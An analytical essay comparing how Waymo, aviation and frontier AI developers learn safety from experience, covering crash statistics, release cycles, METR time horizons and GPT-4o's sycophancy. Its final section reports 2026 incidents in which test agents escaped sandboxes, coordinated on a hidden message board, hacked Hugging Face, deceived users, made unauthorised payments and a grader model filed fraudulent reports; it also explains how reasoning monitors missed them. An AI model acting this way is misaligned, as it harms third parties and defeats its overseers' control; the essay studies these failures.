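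Another complaint is that the benchmark is too easy, since the average human driver includes drunk people and people in old cars with poor brakes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars makes little difference. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Professional drivers are also hard to use as a benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, but Waymo's share of the data was about a million miles, too few to draw conclusions about serious injuries.

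Empty cars are a more awkward problem because they have nobody inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by a similar amount. Under the extreme assumption that half of all Waymo's miles were empty and an empty car could never have an injury crash, the rate on the occupied miles would double to 1.34 per million. That is still 64 percent below the human rate of 3.77.

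The precision of any estimate of Waymo's crash rate depends on how many miles Waymo has driven and how many crashes it has had, and hardly at all on how many miles other people drive. The pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety therefore makes a weak objection when it says that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, as The Verge Today reports.

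The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. They cover surface streets rather than freeways, in cities with little snow.

### The 275 million miles

When Google's project was still small, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving would prove a driverless car safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They used the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound for aircraft. Their answers, at 95 percent confidence, were:

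| What the cars would have to show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| Death rate 20 percent lower | 11 billion |
| Reported injury rate no higher, if nobody is injured | 3.9 million |
| Reported injury rate 20 percent lower | 161 million |

The figures for a 20 percent improvement assume a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and would need evidence from other sources, such as simulations and pilot schemes.

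Waymo probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026 by carrying passengers in thousands of cars, so Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect this evidence before release. When Waymo started driverless service, it had almost no driverless miles and had to rely on tests with safety drivers, simulations and engineering analysis.

Waymo's mileage is more than enough to show a reduction in injuries, because the reduction is so large, but it is barely enough to compare deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. If nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, the company could barely claim to be no worse than human drivers. With one death, the upper bound on its rate would rise to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistical test, and its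 three serious crashes could include deaths. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to the streets where Waymo drives.

At its present pace, Waymo would take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to detect a modest improvement over human drivers. A large improvement could be detected in far fewer miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 6.3 deaths in 580 million miles, so two or fewer deaths with Waymo over that distance would be enough to show a lower rate. If Waymo's true death rate is 80 percent below the human rate, the chance of that result is about 87 percent. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

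Until then, the best evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But such a simulation tests known kinds of crash and can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

### Do old miles still count?

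All these calculations treat the miles as the record of a single driver, but Waymo keeps changing the software, and its fleet now includes two generations of the driving system. Waymo gives three reasons for pooling the miles. Splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Researchers who study automatic braking also pool systems, even from different manufacturers. And because the service has grown so quickly, 79 percent of the miles date from after January 2025.

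The first two reasons explain why pooling is convenient, but they don't justify using miles driven on old software to judge new software. A better argument is that the results have barely changed. The reduction in injury crashes was 80 percent after 7.1 million miles, 82 percent after about 170 million, and 82 percent after 271.3 million. If the reduction had fallen to 50 percent over the last 100 million miles, the overall figure would have dropped to about 70 percent. So the updates have probably not made the cars much worse on average. Because the task and most of the streets stayed the same, this experience is relevant in the same way as airlines' experience with successive versions of a jet.

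The pooled crash record is an average, so a serious fault in one new version may not show up in it. To approve new software, Waymo instead tests each release against set criteria and makes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. The crash record is then a check on whether that process works.

### School buses, floods and roadworks

In December 2025, a post to a safety engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that overall crash rates are not enough, because people also care about particular concentrations of risk and about negligent driving. Waymo had just faced such a case.

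American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one, Michigan Public reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times.

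The cars would slow or stop for the bus, but they sometimes did not stay put because the software gave priority to getting out of other vehicles' way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) gives the number of cars as 3,067. Waymo finished the update 53 days after the first police citation on 25 September, whereas repairing the 737 MAX took about two years.

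The repair may have been incomplete. The district told NHTSA of five more passes in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. It also asked the company to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Some of those cars may still have had the old version, since the roll-out lasted until the 17th.

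A pass that hits nobody doesn't count as a crash, so this fault could not have shown up in Waymo's crash rates until a child got hurt. The fault was a precursor, and people outside the company revealed it after the cars had driven well over 56 million miles.

Waymo responded faster to two later faults by restricting where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, after a car encountered a flooded road, the company barred the fleet from conditions in which it might drive into standing water at speed. According to NHTSA (2026), all 3,791 affected cars had the restriction that day, although the permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall. A few weeks later, Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems in construction zones. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). The freeway restriction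 worked like a grounding limited to one kind of road. Waymo could keep its taxis running on ordinary streets while engineers fixed the fault, an option airlines did not have with the MAX.

Reuters (2026) reported that in May NHTSA was still examining how a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January, and that the NTSB had opened an investigation into another incident that month. One collision does not contradict the low overall rate, but Waymo's record near schools deserves separate scrutiny after the school-bus recall.

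### What the optimist can take from Waymo

LeCun's turbojet argument fits Waymo well. Engineers spent years refining a complicated machine that learns from data, the harm stayed small during that time, and the cars now seem much safer than the drivers they replace. When a fault appears, Waymo can correct every car within days. This case is evidence against the view that AI cannot become safe through experience.

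But Waymo had the time that LeCun's argument requires. Its cars drove for about a decade with people at the wheel, and the company then added cities one by one, so it never had to rely on the cars to do much more than they had already done. Each new version still only drove, whereas a general-purpose model can handle correspondence one month and hack computers the next, and its developer may not know everything it can do.

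Driving is also already dangerous. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013, so a driverless car that is only slightly safer than a human driver can save lives while its makers learn. Waymo cites later RAND modelling that favours early deployment for this reason. An AI model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't replace a more dangerous system, so any harm it does while its developers learn adds to what would have happened without it.

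A bad road crash also kills a few people at most, and the operator has to report it. Even if every car had the same fault, the crashes would happen separately, and Waymo could take the fleet off the road after the first few. Nobody can be sure of limiting the harm in this way when a model writes software or runs on other people's computers.

Even for Waymo, experience carried over less well when conditions changed. Its cars had driven roughly 250 million miles, nearly all on city streets, when the company had to pull them off the freeways. The job, the cities and the cars were the same, but those miles had not prepared the software for freeway roadworks.

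## Frontier language models: release cycles and capability growth

Waymo worked on one task for more than a decade, while the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT release a more capable general-purpose model every few weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

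That figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the gap is smaller than the margin of error. A model can also stay in use after a rival's model takes the lead. For learning from experience, the more important measure is the model generation, the time until the same developer replaces a model with a more capable one. The table lists the main 2026 releases from OpenAI and Anthropic up to November, but omits smaller models and a few versions from the summer.

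| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex (5th) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5th) | |
| April | GPT-5.5 (23rd) | Opus 4.7 (16th) |
| May | | Opus 4.8 (28th) |
| June | | Fable 5 (9th) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Fable 5.2 (9th) |

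GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest main model for seven weeks, and Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus model for six. According to OpenAI's list of releases, GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol. Some of these releases are probably closer to a modified jet than to a new aircraft type, since a developer can train the same underlying model further and give it a new number.

Models usually stay available for a while after a successor appears. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days later. If OpenAI had found a fault on the first day, it would have had less than six months to diagnose and fix it before the removal. Waymo's 53-day school-bus repair would have fitted into that period, but investigators needed about seven months to find out why the Comet had crashed. The 737 MAX took two years to return to service, more than four times as long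 as GPT-5.5's 174 days.

### Measuring how much more a model can do

Replacing a model every six months matters more because the new one can do things the old one couldn't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difference with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

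METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of tasks four times as long.

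METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Two hours is the time a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, would need for such a task; someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

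*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 (METR, 2026). That figure is probably slightly too short, because it was affected by an error, corrected in March, that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. Later estimates are around four months.

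If the horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would have grown about 2.7-fold during GPT-5.5's 174 days. With a doubling time of 89 days it would have grown almost fourfold, and even on the old seven-month trend by about three-quarters. So by the time a model is retired, people are giving its successors tasks that it would mostly have failed.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

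METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had often estimated how long people would need for the long ones instead of timing people doing them. The best models were also completing nearly all the tasks, which made it hard to distinguish a very good model from an even better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

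Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she already thought this was much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

Testing a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in August it still had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, released in April. By four months after release, when such an estimate would arrive, a model is already most of the way to retirement.

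In November METR added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design a test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they were still improving exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

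### Is progress speeding up?

If AI models help to build their successors, the time between generations could shrink further. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the worry that a better model would do more of the research, so the next one would arrive sooner and do still more, and each time the developer would have less time to check the new model before using it to build another.

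Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent range as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain. That same week, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

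Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real but accepts, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring with no other change of pace.

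Industry-wide measures give less support to a recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in its Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. For scale, the last 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The pace has been fairly steady since the April 2024 speed-up. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI also points out that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes them easy to train on, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

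Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He relies largely on OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon should do much better.

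He is probably right about the level, but the same figures suggest that agents are also getting better at real work. In March they completed 23 percent of the tasks that take two to four hours. Seven months later, in October, they completed 35 percent of the tasks that take four to eight hours. This pace roughly matches the doubling time in the original METR paper, although OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents in the meantime.

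Even at the older, slower pace, models' abilities change substantially in the time Boeing needed to repair one piece of software. The argument that AI leaves too little time to learn safety therefore doesn't depend on progress accelerating.

### What a billion users can reveal

AI developers have far more use to learn from than any airline. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Even at one conversation each, that is 34 times as many conversations in a week as the world's jets made flights in all of 2025. At that rate, a failure that happened once in 100 million conversations would happen 12 times a week. Once OpenAI has a fix, it can give it to every user at the same time.

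But somebody has to notice the failure, and a user who gets bad advice may never find out it was bad. If one in a thousand people affected by that failure reported it, OpenAI would get a report every 83 weeks on average, which is more than three times as long as GPT-5.5 was due to stay in ChatGPT. More users would help, but better detection would too and may be easier to achieve. Automated monitoring can search far more conversations than people could read, provided the developer knows what to look for.

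Exposure to users works best for failures that annoy them, such as broken code or a refusal to answer a harmless question. It works less well when users are satisfied with an answer but shouldn't be. For example, someone who gets a model's help writing a computer virus won't complain about it.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon found that the new version agreed with nearly everything. It praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

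OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it by scoring its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests looked fine before the release. A small group of users had also tried the new version and seemed to like it, though in hindsight their approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have backed up their impression, so it went ahead with the release.

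Users then caught the flattery that the tests had missed, and posted examples over the weekend. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The learning cycle took about four days, counted from the end of the update's roll-out.

OpenAI could move that fast partly because it could restore an earlier version that people had been happy with, without needing to understand the fault first. Airlines had no such option with the MAX. But a rollback removes only what the update added, and GPT-4o had a more serious weakness that predated the update.

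In June 2025, newspapers began reporting on people who had developed delusions, with ChatGPT's encouragement, over weeks of conversation. In August the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him in over months. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so that version could not have contributed, and rolling it back did not address whatever role the chatbot played. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation got longer. By then GPT-4o had been in use for 15 months.

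This took so much longer to recognise because total exposure was the wrong measure, as it had been for the Comet's cabins. The risk depended on how long one person had been talking to the model, and a billion short conversations provided little evidence about that. The people affected also often valued the conversations and had no reason to complain, so the alarm came mostly from relatives, journalists and lawyers.

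Rare problems are also hard to detect in a trial. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 of its roughly 800 million users, but a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven. Many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so counting them can't show how much harm the model did.

Even a popular model can be retired. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after many people protested. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after the model's release. Some models therefore last long enough for slow harms to come to light, although GPT-4o lasted partly because of the quality that made it risky.

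### Failures that come with a new ability

Almost any chatbot could have flattered users as GPT-4o did. Other failures require a new ability, and conversations with earlier models don't help predict them.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Five months of GPT-5.5 use could not show what happens when a model with this ability misunderstands its instructions. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

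Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's cyber ability might reach the Critical level, and it strengthened the safeguards for the release. But the warning came from tests of what the model could do, not from operating experience. Such tests are better at finding an ability than at predicting how a model will use it in situations nobody anticipated.

Longer time horizons similarly create new failures. When a model can only manage ten-minute tasks, a person can soon check what it did. A model working through a task that would take a person days makes many more decisions before anyone checks, and it can get much further with a plan it should never have started. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could not have done so if they had lost track after a few steps.

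Safeguards limit what can be learned from public use of a model, as well as the harm it can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This is sensible, but because the safeguards block the model's most dangerous abilities, the millions of conversations with Fable provide good evidence about the safeguards and very little about what Mythos does without them.

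The public has not used the newest models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, all more capable than any the public had used. Anthropic's staff were using such models in their research, so a failure could do damage inside the company, including to the next model, before any customer encountered it.

### What carries over to the next model

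Developers can carry lessons from one release to the next. The lesson from April 2025, for example, applies to any model trained on users' approval, because that training rewards flattery. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Both measures apply to later models too, just as the landing-gear horn was useful on later aircraft.

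Safeguards outside the model probably carry over best from one model to the next. Software that screens requests for help with weapons, or that monitors an agent's actions and stops it, works on the new model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on the model's inner workings. A sandbox that is secure for the old model is also secure for the new one if the new one is no better at breaking out, but that isn't guaranteed. InfoCity reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for GPT-6.2.

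The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models do what people intend) rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. The company attributes the increase to new hires and researchers who moved from other work, and says growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. Staff who have investigated one incident should also recognise the next one faster, though much of what they could teach outsiders stays inside the company.

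Outside testers have more to relearn with each new model. METR (2026) reports that it had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the release and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary, concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. By comparison, Boeing's thousand test flights with the 777 took about seven months.

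Training methods also carry over from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, including for alignment. Each new model should benefit if the methods are sound, but every model in the family may share any hidden flaw in them, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

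But models built with similar methods can behave differently. An AI developer can list its changes to the data and training, as an aircraft manufacturer would for a new system, but it cannot yet predict from that list how the new model will behave. OpenAI has given this as a reason safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, citing "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

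OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, because it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more often pushed ahead with a task without asking for permission. The older model's better behaviour had not carried over, although the two were only weeks apart. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer used the model, and the company hopes to train the same base model again for a later release.

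## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI found out nine days later. Other developers had similar failures that year, but this one has the fullest public record, so it is the best available evidence of how fast an AI developer can detect, diagnose and repair a failure.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws without help. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

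### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, 60 days before the break-in. During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Over the following weeks, more agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both behaviours in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

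On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided the test didn't need to stop. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company mistook the activity for part of a test of the models' abilities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That would have been an easy mistake, since the agents were there to look for security flaws.

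On 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The tests had resumed by 8 July, and that day agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

The repair had lasted a day at most. The security team had fixed a damaged service without understanding what the agents were using it for, much as BOAC returned the Comet to service after many modifications, without knowing why it had crashed.

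Agents had also exceeded their instructions before. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began collecting them for a report on February and March 2026. In 25 of the cases, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone about it.

### The break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test or a similar one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California says in its complaint that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

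Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* how OpenAI then discovered that it was responsible. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on the company's own network, where the agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

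OpenAI's alert therefore came from a second intrusion, into its own systems. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done. Their activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and had ended a week before OpenAI knew about it.

OpenAI had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This comparison favours the monitors, because OpenAI improved them after studying the incident.

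### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face's investigators inferred from records of the agents' actions on its servers that the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could also read the agents' reasoning, and came to a different conclusion. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

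The difficulty of the tasks contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI also found that its own training had encouraged the behaviour. During one run that helped produce the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some scored well that way, so the training reinforced what they had done.

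OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some found the board and refused to take part. Once one agent had found a way out, the others could use it too. A tester who ran each agent separately and counted failures would have badly underestimated the danger, because that calculation assumes the agents fail independently.

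The problems diagnosed needed two kinds of repair. Engineers can close a leak in a sandbox within days of learning about it, but a habit that training has reinforced needs more training, and it is much harder to confirm that the habit has gone.

### The first pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI said it had used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's products stayed available throughout, so its customers faced no disruption comparable to the 20-month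 grounding of the 737 MAX.

The fixes included better-isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI now required monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it used tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also began training models to ask for help or stop when a task was impossible.

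OpenAI tested a safeguard it already used for the public, the instructions and software that normally surround a model in ChatGPT. With these in place, a model was more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left. That is a large improvement, but a single agent started the message board that made the attack possible.

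Anthropic at first said it didn't need to follow OpenAI, because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, 12 days after that report, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

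### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent based on an internal research model escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint gives that date. OpenAI's statement, quoted by ANI, also points to it, since it says training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. NDTV's copy of a news-agency report gives the date as 2 September.

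This was a fairer test of the August repairs, because OpenAI could not have adjusted its monitors to an event that had not happened yet. According to the complaint, which no court has tested, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The 30-minute rule covered only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI may not have classified this alert as one of them.

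Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and testing of its most capable models. California says the pause lasted only five days, whereas OpenAI says 11. The state seems to count from the announcement and OpenAI from the escape.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI described the exercise on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone realised it was a security risk, but more than half a year later they had still not released a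 new version to users.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was not the model that had escaped, but it sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. That behaviour resembles what the agents did in July. Dropping the model did not slow OpenAI's other releases much, since GPT-6.1 Sol came out the next day and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

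On 6 October, after training had resumed, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). An unreliable grader is a particular problem for a developer trying to learn from failures, because a wrong grade can reward the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

### Incidents found months later

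The attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI search its old records. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of incidents from the previous six months. It was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI had promised the framework after the press revealed an incident involving a wiki. The company said it had regarded that incident as similar to cases it had already shared, but accepted that it needed to disclose more, according to its response quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

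By 16 October OpenAI had described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

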